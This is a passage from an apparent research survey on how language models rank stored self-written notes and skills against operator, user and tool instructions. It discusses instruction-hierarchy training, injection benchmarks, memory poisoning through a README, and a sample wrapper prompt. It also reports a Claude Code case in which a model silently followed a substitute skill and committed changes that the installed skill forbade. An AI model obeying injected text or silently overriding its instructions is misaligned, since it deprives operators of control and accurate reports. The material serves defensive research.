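The priority instruction did not bring back the lost rules on any model. With GPT-4.1, takeover rose slightly, from 77% to 82% of outputs. The instruction may still have influenced which skill the model followed. An output that follows only the primary skill scores 60%, while one that follows only the other scores 50%, so a gain of a few points could mean that the model followed the primary skill more often, though the averages can't show whether it did. For an operator who wants the task to take priority over a note, which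 one the model follows matters more than the note's lost rules, so this result is less discouraging than it looks.

The "apply both" condition more directly measures whether a model obeys a stated priority. Although the prompt specified which rule should win, Qwen3-235B followed the primary skill on the contradictory pair 59% of the time and GPT-4.1 73%. Both models recovered most of the exclusive rules in this condition, so they were using both files but often resolved the one true conflict wrongly. They satisfied both entangled rules in only 38% and 32% of outputs, respectively.

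More elaborate instructions did no better. GPT-4.1 followed 63% of the achievable rules when the prompt asked for a checklist of the rules before the answer, and 67% when it wrote a draft with the primary skill and then revised that draft with the other skill.

SkillClash also found that whether earlier or later text prevails depends on the model. The first skill in the prompt accounted for about three quarters of the takeovers on Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1, but 24% on Qwen2.5-7B and only 3% on Phi-4-mini. Products that rely on position, as Codex and Halo do, need that position tested on each model they use.

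### Why the worked examples matter

Removing the worked examples from both files reduced takeover from 45–78% to 7–41% on the six models tested this way. When only one skill kept its example, that skill was the one that took over in 67–93% of takeovers, except with Phi-4-mini, which nearly always followed the skill listed later. Moving the example to the other skill made that skill the one that usually took over. This is probably because an example shows a complete output in one skill's format, and the model copies the whole format, including its omissions.

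The strongest evidence comes from replacing the examples. Razmara and colleagues kept each file's own rules but ended both files with the same example, which followed both skills. Takeover fell to between 1% and 15%, and Qwen3-235B's fully correct outputs rose from 1% to 76%. None of the instructions they added had nearly as large an effect.

With the examples and every interacting rule removed, four of six models still followed all the exclusive rules of both skills 24 to 33 points less often than their single-skill results would predict, so examples don't explain everything. Takeover also depends on the type of job. For database queries, it was at most 19% on every model, because the two skills mostly constrained different parts of the query.

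The risk for operators is that a polished example in a skill file could influence the output more than a one-line format instruction in the task prompt, even if the wrapper ranks the skill lower. SkillClash didn't test this combination, but the results with only one example make it plausible.

### Merging two skills into one file

The best results came from resolving the conflict before the model saw the request. Claude Opus 5.5 read each pair of skills and wrote a single file to replace it. All seven models then followed 96 to 99% of the achievable rules, with no takeover.

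Putting the text into one file is not enough. When a file contained both complete skills with their original examples, takeover stayed between 34% and 73%. A list of the rules without examples did better, and adding Claude's example to the list helped further, raising GPT-4.1's fully correct outputs from 30% to 89%.

The example has to be correct to help much. Across all the merged files, a correct example added 12 to 17 points, while an incorrect one added little or nothing. Claude's examples followed every achievable rule in 30 of 32 files, GPT-4.1's in 17 and Mistral-7B's in none. Correct examples from other models helped about as much as Claude's.

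Weaker models also misjudged how the rules interact. In the step-by-step version of the merge, the model had to label each pair of rules that affect each other before combining the rules. Claude labelled all 48 pairs correctly and reported no false ones. The other seven models got between 2 and 39 right, and they sometimes combined two independent rules into one. An automatic merge by a small model can therefore turn a temporary conflict into a permanent error in the file. A human co-author who hadn't seen the labels also had difficulty, finding every contradictory and shared pair but correctly labelling only 8 of the 16 entangled ones.

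Merging a lesson into the task prompt would make it impossible to tell which sentences came from the operator, as happens with GEPA's rewrites. It would be safer to leave the operator's lines unchanged and rewrite the lesson to fit them, with an example in the operator's format, though this goes beyond what Razmara and colleagues tested.

### What carries over to a task prompt and a note

SkillClash tests two files of equal rank. The system prompt included an instruction to follow both, and only the added priority line gave either file more authority. A task prompt comes from the operator or user and describes the present job, so there may be better reasons for a model to favour it over a note. Developers also train some models to rank their instruction sources. The results therefore don't show how often models will follow a note over the task prompt.

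These results show that a model can stop following compatible requirements as well as conflicting ones, and that telling it which instructions take priority doesn't reliably prevent this. In the same way, a note that conflicts with one line of the task prompt could make the model less likely to follow the other lines.

The researchers wrote the skills and filled them with rules about form, which probably makes takeover more frequent than with ordinary files. The tested models are also no longer current; Claude Opus 5.5 wrote merged files but was not tested. Strong models did better than small ones under the "apply both" instruction, which suggests that newer models might do better with an explicit request. There was no such trend under the bare priority instruction, where GPT-4.1 did about as well as the small models.

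Activation steering, which had partly worked for conflicts between the system prompt and the user, had similar results here. On three small models, Razmara and colleagues used it to reverse which skill won in 38 to 49% of takeovers, but at most 13% of the steered outputs followed both skills. Takeover seems to work like a choice between two formats, so a rule that influences the choice won't necessarily make the model combine them.

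### Co-installed skills in Claude Code

With real skills, the effect is smaller and starts earlier. In *One Skill Too Many*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Code, which gives the model only the names and descriptions of the installed skills until it chooses one and reads the full instructions. They estimated from 20,947 public repositories that nearly one in four installed skills is installed alongside another for the same job. They then ran 312 pairs on three models with the installed skill alone, a similar one added, and an unrelated one added.

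The similar skill reduced use of the installed skill by 19.9 percentage points, and an unrelated skill reduced it by 5.9. Task completion did not fall. Yan and colleagues also identified core functions, the requirements that a capable model wouldn't meet without the skill. Compliance with the core functions included in only the installed skill fell by 5.6 points on average, mostly because some runs never used that skill.

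In one case, a project's skill for saving a handoff note forbade any change to the version history. After the researchers added a similar skill, the model used that one instead and committed the work. It completed the task but didn't mention which skill it had followed. Across all runs where a similar skill replaced the installed one, the final reply named the skill only 0.9% of the time. A test of task completion would have passed these silent overrides.

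A precedence rule inside the full instructions has no effect if the model never opens them. Yan and colleagues instead tested a hook that blocked the first attempt to read the similar skill. The model switched to the installed skill in 96% of cases, and compliance with that skill's exclusive core functions returned to the level of runs that had opened it first. Blocking works here because the installed skill is meant to take precedence, but it also discards the compatible advice in the similar skill, which a merged file would keep.

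Having the software rank guidance before the model chooses is not fully reliable either. In Claude Code, a personal skill replaces a project skill of the same name in the skill list. Models still read the replaced skill's files in 29.2% of runs because the files remained on disk.

The closest comparison with SkillClash comes from runs in which Claude Code used both skills. Razmara and colleagues reanalysed Yan and colleagues' published summaries and found that these runs met the installed skill's exclusive requirements about 8 points less often than runs with that skill alone. In SkillClash, the drop on rules that could always hold was 28 to 35 points. However, nobody randomly assigned which skills the Claude Code runs would use, and harder tasks might have led the model to open both. Listing order mattered a great deal in SkillClash but changed the use of the installed skill by only 0.6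 points in Claude Code, where it applied to short descriptions rather than full sets of rules.

### A wrapper for the JSON example

The wrapper below turns the note in the JSON example into a guarded secondary instruction, which is learned guidance that the prompt explicitly ranks below the task and limits in what it may change. The example's three task lines tell the model what source to use (only the passage), what to return (a bare JSON object) and when to write UNANSWERABLE. The wrapper, which is invented and untested, would go between those lines and the question.

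> Notes from earlier jobs start here. Even recent notes may be wrong for this question.
>
> [notes]
>
> Notes from earlier jobs end here.
>
> 1. Task lines 1 to 3 outrank every note. A note cannot change which material you use, the form of the output, or when the answer is UNANSWERABLE.
> 2. Use notes only for advice on how to find the answer in the passage.
> 3. If part of a note conflicts with a task line, ignore that part and use the rest. Do not mention the conflict in the output.
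> 4. Before you reply, check that the passage supports the answer and that the output is a single JSON object with the key "answer" and nothing else.
> 5. For example, suppose the passage says only that a library opened in 1904. If the question is when it opened, the whole output is `{"answer": "1904"}`. If the question is who designed it, the whole output is `{"answer": "UNANSWERABLE"}`.

The opening and closing lines make it easy for a developer to remove the notes and rerun the same questions. The phrase about recent notes is a response to Hu and Ramachandran's result. Leaving out the dates would also be reasonable for lessons about method.

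Clause 1 refers to the operator's lines because the user's question contains no format requirement that could take priority over a note. It also lists the three things a note must not change, so the model doesn't have to work out for itself that "explain the reasoning" conflicts with the format. SkillClash suggests that this clause will fail fairly often if used alone.

Clause 2 limits the scope of the notes. It would keep a lesson such as "check the footnotes for dates" and exclude one that supplies likely answers from other documents. However, a correct note about what an abbreviation means in these passages might also go unused.

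Under clause 3, the model should still use the rest of a note when one part conflicts with the task, although the "apply both" results show that small models often drop the rest anyway. The ban on mentioning the conflict follows from line 2 of the task, which leaves no room for a comment. If the system has a separate log or reasoning channel, the model should report the conflict there so that the people who maintain the notes learn that a note is bad.

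The checks in clause 4 are specific, unlike Chen, Bai and Yuille's general warning. It is an open question whether being specific keeps a model from distrusting useful notes. The model would also be checking its own work, so this clause can't replace a program that parses the output.

Clause 5 has the best experimental support, although it comes from pairs of skills. Both examples use the required format, and one declines to answer. A single example with UNANSWERABLE might teach the model to decline too often, as the stored "N/A" lesson did in *Hippo*. For the same reason, any worked example inside a note should use the operator's format or be removed before the note is inserted.

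With these clauses added, the model can use almost none of the note "Always give a concrete answer and explain the reasoning". An operator who has noticed the conflict would do better to delete the note or replace it with "When the passage settles the question, give the exact value". The wrapper is meant for conflicts that nobody has noticed yet.

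## What rank should an instruction hierarchy give to guidance the system wrote itself?

A wrapper states a rank in the prompt and relies on the model to apply it. Companies that build models can also train them to rank instruction sources by authority, even when the prompt doesn't mention a ranking. Such a ranking is usually called an instruction hierarchy. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) set out the version that later work builds on, which puts system messages from the application's developer first, user messages second, and third-party content such as web pages last.

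Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to stop attacks such as an email containing an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. They compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. A lesson the system wrote during an earlier job differs from an attack because nobody planted it and it is often worth following, but a model that ranks its sources still has to give the lesson a rank.

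### How a model learns the ranking

Wallace and colleagues separate aligned instructions, which share the goals and constraints of the higher-ranked text, from misaligned ones. They do this because a model that ignored every lower-ranked instruction would resist attacks but be of little use. If the system message sets up a car-sales assistant, a user's request to reply in Spanish is aligned, while a request to sell a car for one dollar is misaligned. A question about the Navier-Stokes equation is also misaligned because it is unrelated to selling cars, even though it doesn't contradict the system message. The model should follow aligned instructions and ignore misaligned ones, or refuse if it has no other way to proceed.

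Let $H$ be the higher-ranked text, $g$ a lower-ranked instruction, and $f$ the response that a model gives to a prompt. Apart from the refusals, the response the model should learn is

$$y^*(H, g) = \begin{cases} f(H + g) & \text{if } g \text{ is aligned with } H \\ f(H) & \text{if } g \text{ is misaligned with } H \end{cases}$$

For aligned examples, an LLM writes a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and splits it into parts. The researchers place the parts at different levels of the hierarchy, and the model being trained learns to respond as if the whole request had been in the system message. For misaligned examples, it learns to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text.

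This definition covers some cases of widened scope that a simple precedence rule misses. GEPA's advice to delete the original photo directories doesn't conflict with a request to compress a folder, so a rule that only resolves conflicts would let it through. A model with this training could reject the advice because deletion isn't part of the goal. However, the model has to judge what belongs to the goal, because good advice, such as the lesson to keep requesting pages until nothing comes back, may also go beyond the literal request.

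Two choices in the training data would work against learned guidance. For closed tasks, such as summarizing or translating a supplied text, Wallace and colleagues assume that no aligned instructions exist, so the model should treat everything in the user message as data. They also treat every instruction in a web page or other tool output as misaligned. Under that rule, the model should ignore a playbook that arrives as a tool result, even if its lessons are good.

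"The Instruction Hierarchy" compares GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on these examples with a version that had the same training without them. Training on the examples improved robustness to attacks by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data. The trained model also refused more harmless requests on two tests designed to resemble attacks. Stating the ranking in the system message, with numbered priorities from 0 for the system message to 30 for text from tools, worked far less well than training. Combining the two sometimes worked best. These results are for a model from 2024, and newer models respond better to a stated ranking.

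### Where a stored note fits

In an example conversation, Wallace and colleagues (2024) rank the model's own outputs below user messages and above tool outputs. These model outputs are the replies and tool calls of the current conversation. A stored lesson normally comes back in another kind of message, so it doesn't get that rank.

The software that assembles the prompt decides what rank the guidance gets. OpenAI (2024) explains in an early version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, that the application, never the model, sets a message's role. A developer who puts lessons in the system message therefore gives them the operator's rank, perhaps without meaning to. ReasoningBank uses the system message for conclusions that a model drew from a single task.

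OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, but the basic design remains. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls this design the Chain of Command and explains that each policy and instruction has an authority level. The October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025), says these levels exist because broad goals can't settle what to do when they conflict in a particular case. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi's commentary on an earlier revision, lists the levels from highest to lowest as platform, developer, user, guideline and untrusted text.

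That list doesn't name stored notes, so their rank has to be inferred. A lesson written in good faith seems to fit best at the Guideline level, which is below anything the developer or user asks for but above text the model has no reason to trust. However, a note pasted into the developer's message as ordinary text will look like a developer instruction.

Quoting a self-written note can change its rank. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* reproduces a rule from the spec's 2024 version that the model must, by default, treat any instructions inside quotation marks, JSON, XML, file attachments or tool outputs as information. Explicit unquoted text can override this default. So a quoted note would have no authority of its own, even inside a developer message. Its authority would depend on the unquoted text around it, and a sentence there such as "follow these lessons" would turn the note back into a set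 of instructions.

*Claude’s new constitution* names Anthropic, operators and users as Claude's principals, the parties on whose behalf it acts. Claude isn't one of its own principals, so a note it wrote has no principal's authority unless a principal adopts it. An operator who puts the note in the system prompt arguably does that. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and notes that some specialized ones don't fully fit it, so this inference may not hold for those.

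*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) distinguishes content supplied for a task from authority delegated to govern it. In its example, a system prompt requires the assistant to obey a permission checker. The checker's output has authority because the system prompt grants it, while a document that merely claims to contain such a decision has none. Clause 2 of the wrapper for the JSON example gives notes limited authority in the same way.

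A note's origin matters too. In one group of IH-Benchmark tests, a repository's README contains an instruction to save a claim to memory, such as that the user runs Ubuntu 24.04. If the agent saves the claim and it later appears in the system prompt, text from a file has moved from the lowest rank to the highest. One possible safeguard is to rank a note no higher than its lowest-ranked source. Applied strictly, this would give nearly every lesson the lowest rank, because agents learn mostly from tool results. The limit makes more sense for instructions copied from a source than for conclusions the system drew from its own attempts.

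### Training on simple conflicts

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes IH-Challenge, a dataset for training models to prioritize instructions in the order system, developer, user, tool. In each task, a message from a higher role gives an instruction, such as "answer only yes or no", and a message from a lower role is written to make the model break it. The model receives a reward if its response satisfies the higher role's instruction.

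OpenAI kept the tasks simple for three reasons. If an instruction is complicated, the model may fail only because it can't carry it out. If another LLM does the grading, its mistakes distort the reward, so a short Python script grades every response. And if refusing always earned a reward, the model would learn to refuse everything, so no single shortcut works on all the tasks.

| Test | GPT-5 Mini | After training |
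|---|---|---|
| System against user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer against user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System against developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Overrefusal test from IH-Challenge (higher is better) | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Chat win rate against the older model o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The training helped with conflicts between user messages and either system or developer messages, but not with conflicts between system and developer messages. A note would conflict with the operator's instructions in this second way if a product stored one in the system message and the other in the developer message. OpenAI lists the last three rows under the heading "no capability regressions", but the chat win rate and the preference score both fell by about 0.05. None of the published results concern memory.

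### Training a model to reason about rank

A model can also reason about which instruction ranks higher before it answers. Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) trained open models to do this in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, using VerIH, a dataset of 7,192 pairs of system and user prompts. In half of the pairs, an LLM rewrote the user prompt to conflict with the system prompt. In one of these mild conflicts, the system prompt asks for at least eight highlighted sections, and the rewritten user prompt asks for a concise answer with no special formatting. A well-meant lesson that a system wrote for itself might conflict with a format instruction in the same way.

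During training, a short hint in the system prompt instructs the model to think about how the system and user prompts relate, and to follow the system prompt if they conflict. The model writes its reasoning and then its answer. A program rewards the answer if it meets the system prompt's requirement. When the prompts conflict, the model should still help with any parts of the user's request that are compatible with the system prompt.

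The table gives results on the conflict part of IHEval, a separate benchmark:

| Model | Reasoning only | Reasoning with the hint | Reasoning with the hint, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 20.2% | 20.0% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1% | 34.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.8% | 46.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 47.8% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.1% | 91.0% | 92.5% |

For the newest and largest model, the hint alone produced nearly all of the improvement. SkillClash found almost no benefit from a priority line, but its two skill files were in the same system prompt. The hint here refers to system and user roles, which the model can already tell apart by their labels. This may explain why stating a rank helped so much more, but the models also differ, and no experiment separates the two explanations.

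Variations on Qwen3-8B show which parts of the training mattered. Training with only aligned examples gave a conflict score of 54.0%. Training without reasoning gave 45.3%, and the score on prompts with no conflict fell from 89.9% to 57.0%. Such a decline in following compatible instructions would defeat the purpose of a playbook. Training the model to imitate a stronger model's answers gave slightly higher conflict scores, up to 66.4%, but lowered its performance on mathematics. Forcing the trained model to reason for longer brought no significant gain.

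Zheng and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on conflicts between user requests and OpenAI's usage policy. Compliance was 74.3% with reasoning alone, 86.6% with the hint and the policy in the system prompt, and 89.7% when the model was also trained. Most of this gain, too, came from telling the model which instructions take priority. These conflicts involve a provider's policy rather than guidance the system wrote itself, but they are closer to real use than the synthetic training pairs.

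### Marking the source inside the model

Role labels are themselves tokens in the sequence, and their influence can fade among thousands of others. Instructional Segment Embedding, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, attaches the source to every token. A model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the later layers process. With segment embeddings, the input for token $i$ becomes

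$$x_i = e(\text{token}_i) + s(\text{source}_i)$$

where $e$ is the ordinary embedding and $s$ is a learned vector for system, user or data text. The sum doesn't decide a conflict by itself. The model still has to learn from training examples which source prevails, but it can identify the source at every token.

*Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (Moon, Hwang and Jung, 2026) reports that this method improved robustness on hierarchy tests. The paper's own experiments fit the same explanation. Models followed the ranking slightly more often when the two conflicting instructions were in different languages. The average gain was 3.0 percentage points, and 12 of 13 models improved. The change of language may help models keep the two instructions apart, but Moon and colleagues did not test the mechanism.

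A developer could add a vector for learned guidance, which would give that guidance its own tier wherever it appeared in the prompt. This would require new training examples in which the guidance is sometimes right and sometimes wrong for the task. It would also require access to the model's weights, so an operator who uses the model through a company's API can't do it.

### Schemes with many levels

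A ranking with more levels can include one for notes without requiring changes to the model's architecture. The prompt assigns each source an explicit level, and the instruction with the higher level takes precedence. McCauley and colleagues cite *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), which tests conflicts among many levels. Halo's ten layers are a commercial example. Wallace and colleagues wrote an early version, with four numbered priorities, into a system message.

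Explicit levels give notes a clear rank, but they don't ensure that the model applies it, as the weak result for numbered priorities in 2024 shows. The model can't determine from a level whether a conflict exists. More levels also give the operator more chances to misplace a source, as Halo's contradictory rule about Custom Instructions shows.

### How well do models keep the ranking?

IH-Benchmark, by McCauley, Kan and Martin of the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, five times each. In one part, the user asks for something that the system prompt forbids. In the other, the user sets a harmless task and a tool's output contains a conflicting instruction. On average, models followed the system prompt over the user in 84.6% of cases and the user's task over the tool output in 69.6%.

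The format results are the most relevant to learned guidance:

| Model | System over user, all | System over user, format | User over tool, all | User over tool, format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 91.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT 5.4 (medium reasoning) | 98.3% | 97.9% | 97.2% | 87.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.3% | 88.8% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 82.3% | 71.9% | 38.0% |
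| Grok 4.20 (reasoning) | 92.7% | 98.2% | 61.2% | 52.8% |
| Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 60.4% | 62.0% | 5.4% | 1.1% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 84.5% | 69.6% | 49.8% |

When a tool output contained a request for capital letters, an emoji or another language, models resisted 49.8% of the time. They resisted unauthorized actions 77.7% of the time and disclosures 80.3% of the time. The gap was wider for GLM 5, which resisted 91.8% of unauthorized actions but only 38.0% of format changes. A developer who tests only whether an assistant refuses dangerous instructions could easily miss that it accepts harmless changes to its output. The user in these tests often hadn't specified the format that the tool output changed, so models might resist more often when the prompt states the format explicitly.

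Wording the requirement more strongly helped some models far more than others. Adding a detailed warning about tool outputs to the system prompt raised average compliance in the tool tests from 63.4% to 76.2%. Grok 4.20 went from 31.0% to 88.9%, but Nova 2 Lite, which started at almost the same level, reached only 35.2%. In the system-versus-user tests, adding clauses against attempts to override the rule raised the average from 78.3% to 93.2%. These gains make a stated rank worth trying, as long as the operator measures its effect on the model in use.

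Moon and colleagues tested 13 models on their own benchmark, XIH-Bench, which has conflicts about format, task, access codes and persona in six languages. They measured how much of a model's performance survives a conflict:

$$\text{HCR} = \frac{\text{score with the conflicting instruction}}{\text{score without it}}$$

Each score is divided by the model's score without a conflict, so a model doesn't lose points for tasks it couldn't do anyway. The averages were 45.2% for system over user, 56.1% for system over tool and 60.9% for user over tool. Averaged over the six languages, GPT-5 kept about 97% of its score without a conflict and Qwen3-30B kept about 21%.

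Models resisted user messages more easily than tool outputs in IH-Benchmark, but less easily in XIH-Bench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 91% on both parts of IH-Benchmark and about 61% on XIH-Bench. The benchmarks test different conflicts and score them differently, so neither measures how often a model follows its hierarchy in general. Scores vary widely between models on both benchmarks, and neither includes the most recently released models.

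### Preferences that ignore rank

Rank alone doesn't determine which instruction a model follows. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six older models. When given only one requirement, each model followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When the system and user messages contained incompatible requirements, such as at least ten sentences and fewer than five, the models followed the system message only 10% to 46% of the time on average.

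To find out what the models preferred when nothing had priority, Geng and colleagues put both requirements in the user message, in both orders. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates at which a model follows each requirement, its bias is

$$\text{CB} = \frac{R_2 - R_1}{R_1 + R_2}$$

A value of 0.5 means that the model follows the second requirement three times as often as the first, and many biases were larger. All six models were biased toward lowercase over capitals, more sentences over fewer, and leaving out given keywords over including them.

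The models include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the compliance rates are out of date. The models' biases still suggest why some lessons are harder to keep subordinate than others. A lesson that asks for an explanation calls for more sentences, which all these models already favoured, while a lesson to answer in capitals would go against their bias.

Claims of social authority also worked better than message roles. When GPT-4o-mini followed exactly one of the two conflicting requirements, it followed the one in the system message 47.5% of the time. When both were in one user message and one was said to be backed by 90% of experts, it chose that one 77.8% of the time. A model might also take the "helpful" counts in ACE's playbook as a sign of consensus, even for a harmful lesson. Nobody has tested this, but a developer can easily leave the counts out of the prompt.

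### Has anyone tested self-written memory?

None of these benchmarks uses notes that a model wrote after earlier jobs as a source of instructions. In IH-Benchmark, the agent can write to memory, and the test checks whether a tool output can get the agent to save a claim. It doesn't check what happens when a later prompt contains that claim. McCauley and colleagues leave retained information to future multi-turn tests. They also cite Agent Security Bench, which covers memory mechanisms but concerns attacks.

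IHEval comes somewhat closer, because its sources include conversation history. Zheng and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B's score on its multi-turn conflicts from 40.6% with the hint to 84.5% after training, even though the training data was all single-turn. This suggests that a learned ranking can carry over to settings the training didn't cover. However, conversation history differs from a playbook, which the model receives without the exchange that produced it and which has been useful before.

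The difference also matters for training. There is no legitimate reason for tool outputs in these tests to contain instructions, so a model can score perfectly by ignoring any that appear there. If it also ignored the instructions in its playbook, it would lose the benefit of having one.

### What each placement predicts for the JSON example

Suppose the operator's three lines are in the system message, and the passage about the bridge and the question of who designed it are in the user message. The stored note is still "Always give a concrete answer and explain the reasoning." If the model applies the ranking perfectly, its position leads to these predictions:

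| Where the note goes | Rank | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message | Equal to the task lines | Undetermined | Order, wording and habit decide |
| User message | Below the task lines, equal to the question | `{"answer": "UNANSWERABLE"}` | The note looks like the user's own request |
| Earlier assistant message | Below the question, above tool outputs | `{"answer": "UNANSWERABLE"}` | No test here measures this position for notes |
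| Tool result | Lowest | `{"answer": "UNANSWERABLE"}` | The model may ignore good notes too |
| Separate tier, with training | Below the question, above tool outputs | `{"answer": "UNANSWERABLE"}` | The operator needs a model with this training |

Real models will do worse than the table shows. For the user message, the average format score in IH-Benchmark suggests that line 2 would hold about five times in six, while XIH-Bench suggests a much lower rate across its four kinds of conflict. Line 3 may hold less often than line 2, because "always give a concrete answer" conflicts with it indirectly, without mentioning UNANSWERABLE. In IH-Benchmark, models upheld the system prompt slightly less often against indirect requests (83.1%) than against direct ones (85.8%).

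Placing stored notes above the operator's instructions can also make a better-trained model do worse. Suppose the operator's instructions are in a developer message and the product adds stored notes to a system message, which ranks higher. A note to explain reasoning then outranks the operator's instruction to return JSON. A model that follows the hierarchy perfectly will explain its reasoning and break the JSON, while a less obedient one might happen to keep the format.

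A lower position is worth choosing only if it reduces harm from bad notes more than it reduces the benefit of good ones. Let $q$ be the share of cases in which the note conflicts with the task, $b$ the gain from following a compatible note, and $d$ the loss from following a conflicting one. If the model follows compatible notes at rate $f_a$ and conflicting ones at rate $f_c$, the average value of inserting notes is

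$$V = (1-q)\,f_a\,b - q\,f_c\,d$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of notes conflict, a good note adds 5 points and a bad one subtracts 60. If moving the notes lowers $f_a$ from 80% to 60%, the operator loses 0.95 points on average. The move must also lower $f_c$ by about 32 percentage points to offset that loss.

Among the studies here, the only direct evidence on placement is discouraging. When Chen, Bai and Yuille moved memories out of the system prompt, $f_a$ apparently fell while $f_c$ hardly changed. Their models had not been trained on notes as a separate source, so the result doesn't show that a dedicated tier would fail the same way.

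Learned guidance should therefore rank below the operator's and the user's instructions and above untrusted text, and the model should follow it only where it is aligned with the task. Wallace and colleagues give the model's own outputs a similar rank. The common message roles don't offer that rank for stored notes, so an operator has to approximate it. Putting the notes in the system message with a wrapper that states their lower rank keeps them usable, and the results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B suggest that newer models may respond well to such a statement. If the notes go in the user message instead, the task lines actually outrank them, but the wrapper has to make clear that the user didn't write them.

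## How can harmful guidance be found before it is used?

A low rank limits what a bad lesson can do, but keeping the lesson out of the prompt would be safer. That requires telling bad lessons from good ones, which the systems that write playbooks do poorly. Pham and colleagues, who found the `complete_task` lesson, tested ACE in eleven settings. Each setting paired a model with one of three benchmarks, and the AppWorld settings also used one of two kinds of feedback. The other two benchmarks were WebShop, where an agent buys a product that fits a description, and ALFWorld, where it does chores in a household described in text.

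ACE wrote three playbooks per setting from the same training tasks. The researchers called a playbook harmful if the model scored more than 5 points lower with it than without a playbook, because rescoring the same playbook never changed the result by more than 5 points. Of the first playbooks written for each of the eleven settings, five helped, two made little difference and four were harmful. On ALFWorld, the first playbook raised Qwen3.8-27B's success from 74.9 to 97.5. On AppWorld with pass/fail feedback, all three of the same model's playbooks were harmful, and the worst lowered its score by 69.6 points.

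The same model and tasks can produce either a helpful or a harmful playbook. When Qwen3.8-27B received the result of each unit test on AppWorld, its three playbooks scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0, compared with 78.4 without a playbook. The three runs differed only in the order of the training tasks and in the random sampling of the agent's output. Six settings produced at least one harmful playbook, and three of those six also produced one that improved the score. Dynamic Cheatsheet was also unstable. With Qwen3.5-9B on WebShop, one of its cheatsheets raised the score by 13.2 points and another lowered it by 14.0. A developer who regenerates a tested playbook therefore has to test the new one.

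ACE's own tags don't reliably identify harmful guidance. In the four settings where the first playbook was harmful, Pham and colleagues kept only the lessons with the best tags, about 40% of the text. Three of the four shortened playbooks were still harmful. Across 81 groups of lessons, the rank correlation between helpful tags and measured effect was 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

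### Leaving lessons out at random

Pham and colleagues' alternative, Randomized Block Curation, ignores the tags and measures what happens when lessons are missing. It runs after ACE or Dynamic Cheatsheet has written its playbooks, on practice tasks that are separate from the final test:

1. As in the comparison that exposed the `complete_task` lesson, the method groups related lessons into eight blocks and includes each in a practice run independently, with probability one half.
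2. It estimates each block's effect from the scores of the runs with and without it.
3. It keeps the blocks with a positive estimate, best first, up to 40% of the playbook's length.
4. It repeats this for three playbooks, then scores seven candidates on fresh practice runs: the three shortened playbooks, the three whole ones and no playbook. The best candidate goes into use.

Let $y$ be the score of a run, and let $z_j$ be 1 if the run included block $j$ and 0 if it didn't. The effect of the block is

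$$\theta_j = \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid z_j = 1\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid z_j = 0\,]$$

Because blocks are included at random, the runs with a given block have, on average, the same tasks and the same other blocks as the runs without it, so the difference in success is due to that block. In practice, a regression estimates all eight effects together and accounts for differences in task difficulty.

Suppose a playbook has only two blocks, A and B, with these invented success rates:

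| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 60% | 50% |
| With A | 70% | 56% |

The effect of A is the average of its row minus the average of the row above, $63 - 55 = 8$ points. The effect of B is $53 - 65 = -12$ points. A developer who tested only the whole playbook would get 56%, four points below the score with no playbook, and discard the playbook. Randomized Block Curation would keep A and reach 70%.

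The method measures blocks because single lessons have effects too small to detect. The standard error of an estimate from $n$ runs is about $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score and is at most 0.5 for a pass/fail score. A practice round on AppWorld has 684 runs, which gives a standard error of up to 3.8 points. That is precise enough to detect a 12-point effect but not a 1-point effect. Because blocks are included at random, every run contributes to all eight estimates. Removing one block at a time would take 4.5 times as many runs for the same precision.

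### Most of the gain comes from choosing

The researchers compared several ways of deciding what to put in the prompt, over the eleven ACE settings and eight more with Dynamic Cheatsheet:

| What goes into the prompt | ACE | Dynamic Cheatsheet | All 19 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 54.4 | 53.8 | 54.1 |
| The whole playbook | 51.2 | 61.3 | 55.5 |
| The lessons that the system rates highest | 50.9 | 57.7 | 53.8 |
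| The lessons most similar to the task | 50.0 | 58.9 | 53.8 |
| The best blocks of one playbook | 61.9 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| The best of three whole playbooks, or none | 66.1 | 66.9 | 66.4 |
| Randomized Block Curation in full | 67.2 | 66.5 | 66.9 |

The full method averaged 66.9, compared with 55.5 for the whole playbook and 54.1 for no playbook. The comparison with the whole playbook somewhat favors the full method, which could pick the best of three playbooks, while the second row averages over all three. A fairer comparison is the second-to-last row, where testing three whole playbooks with the option of using none gave 66.4. On AppWorld, this simpler procedure takes about 2,000 agent runs, including those that produce the playbooks, while the full method takes about 4,600. A developer with a limited budget should probably start with the simpler procedure.

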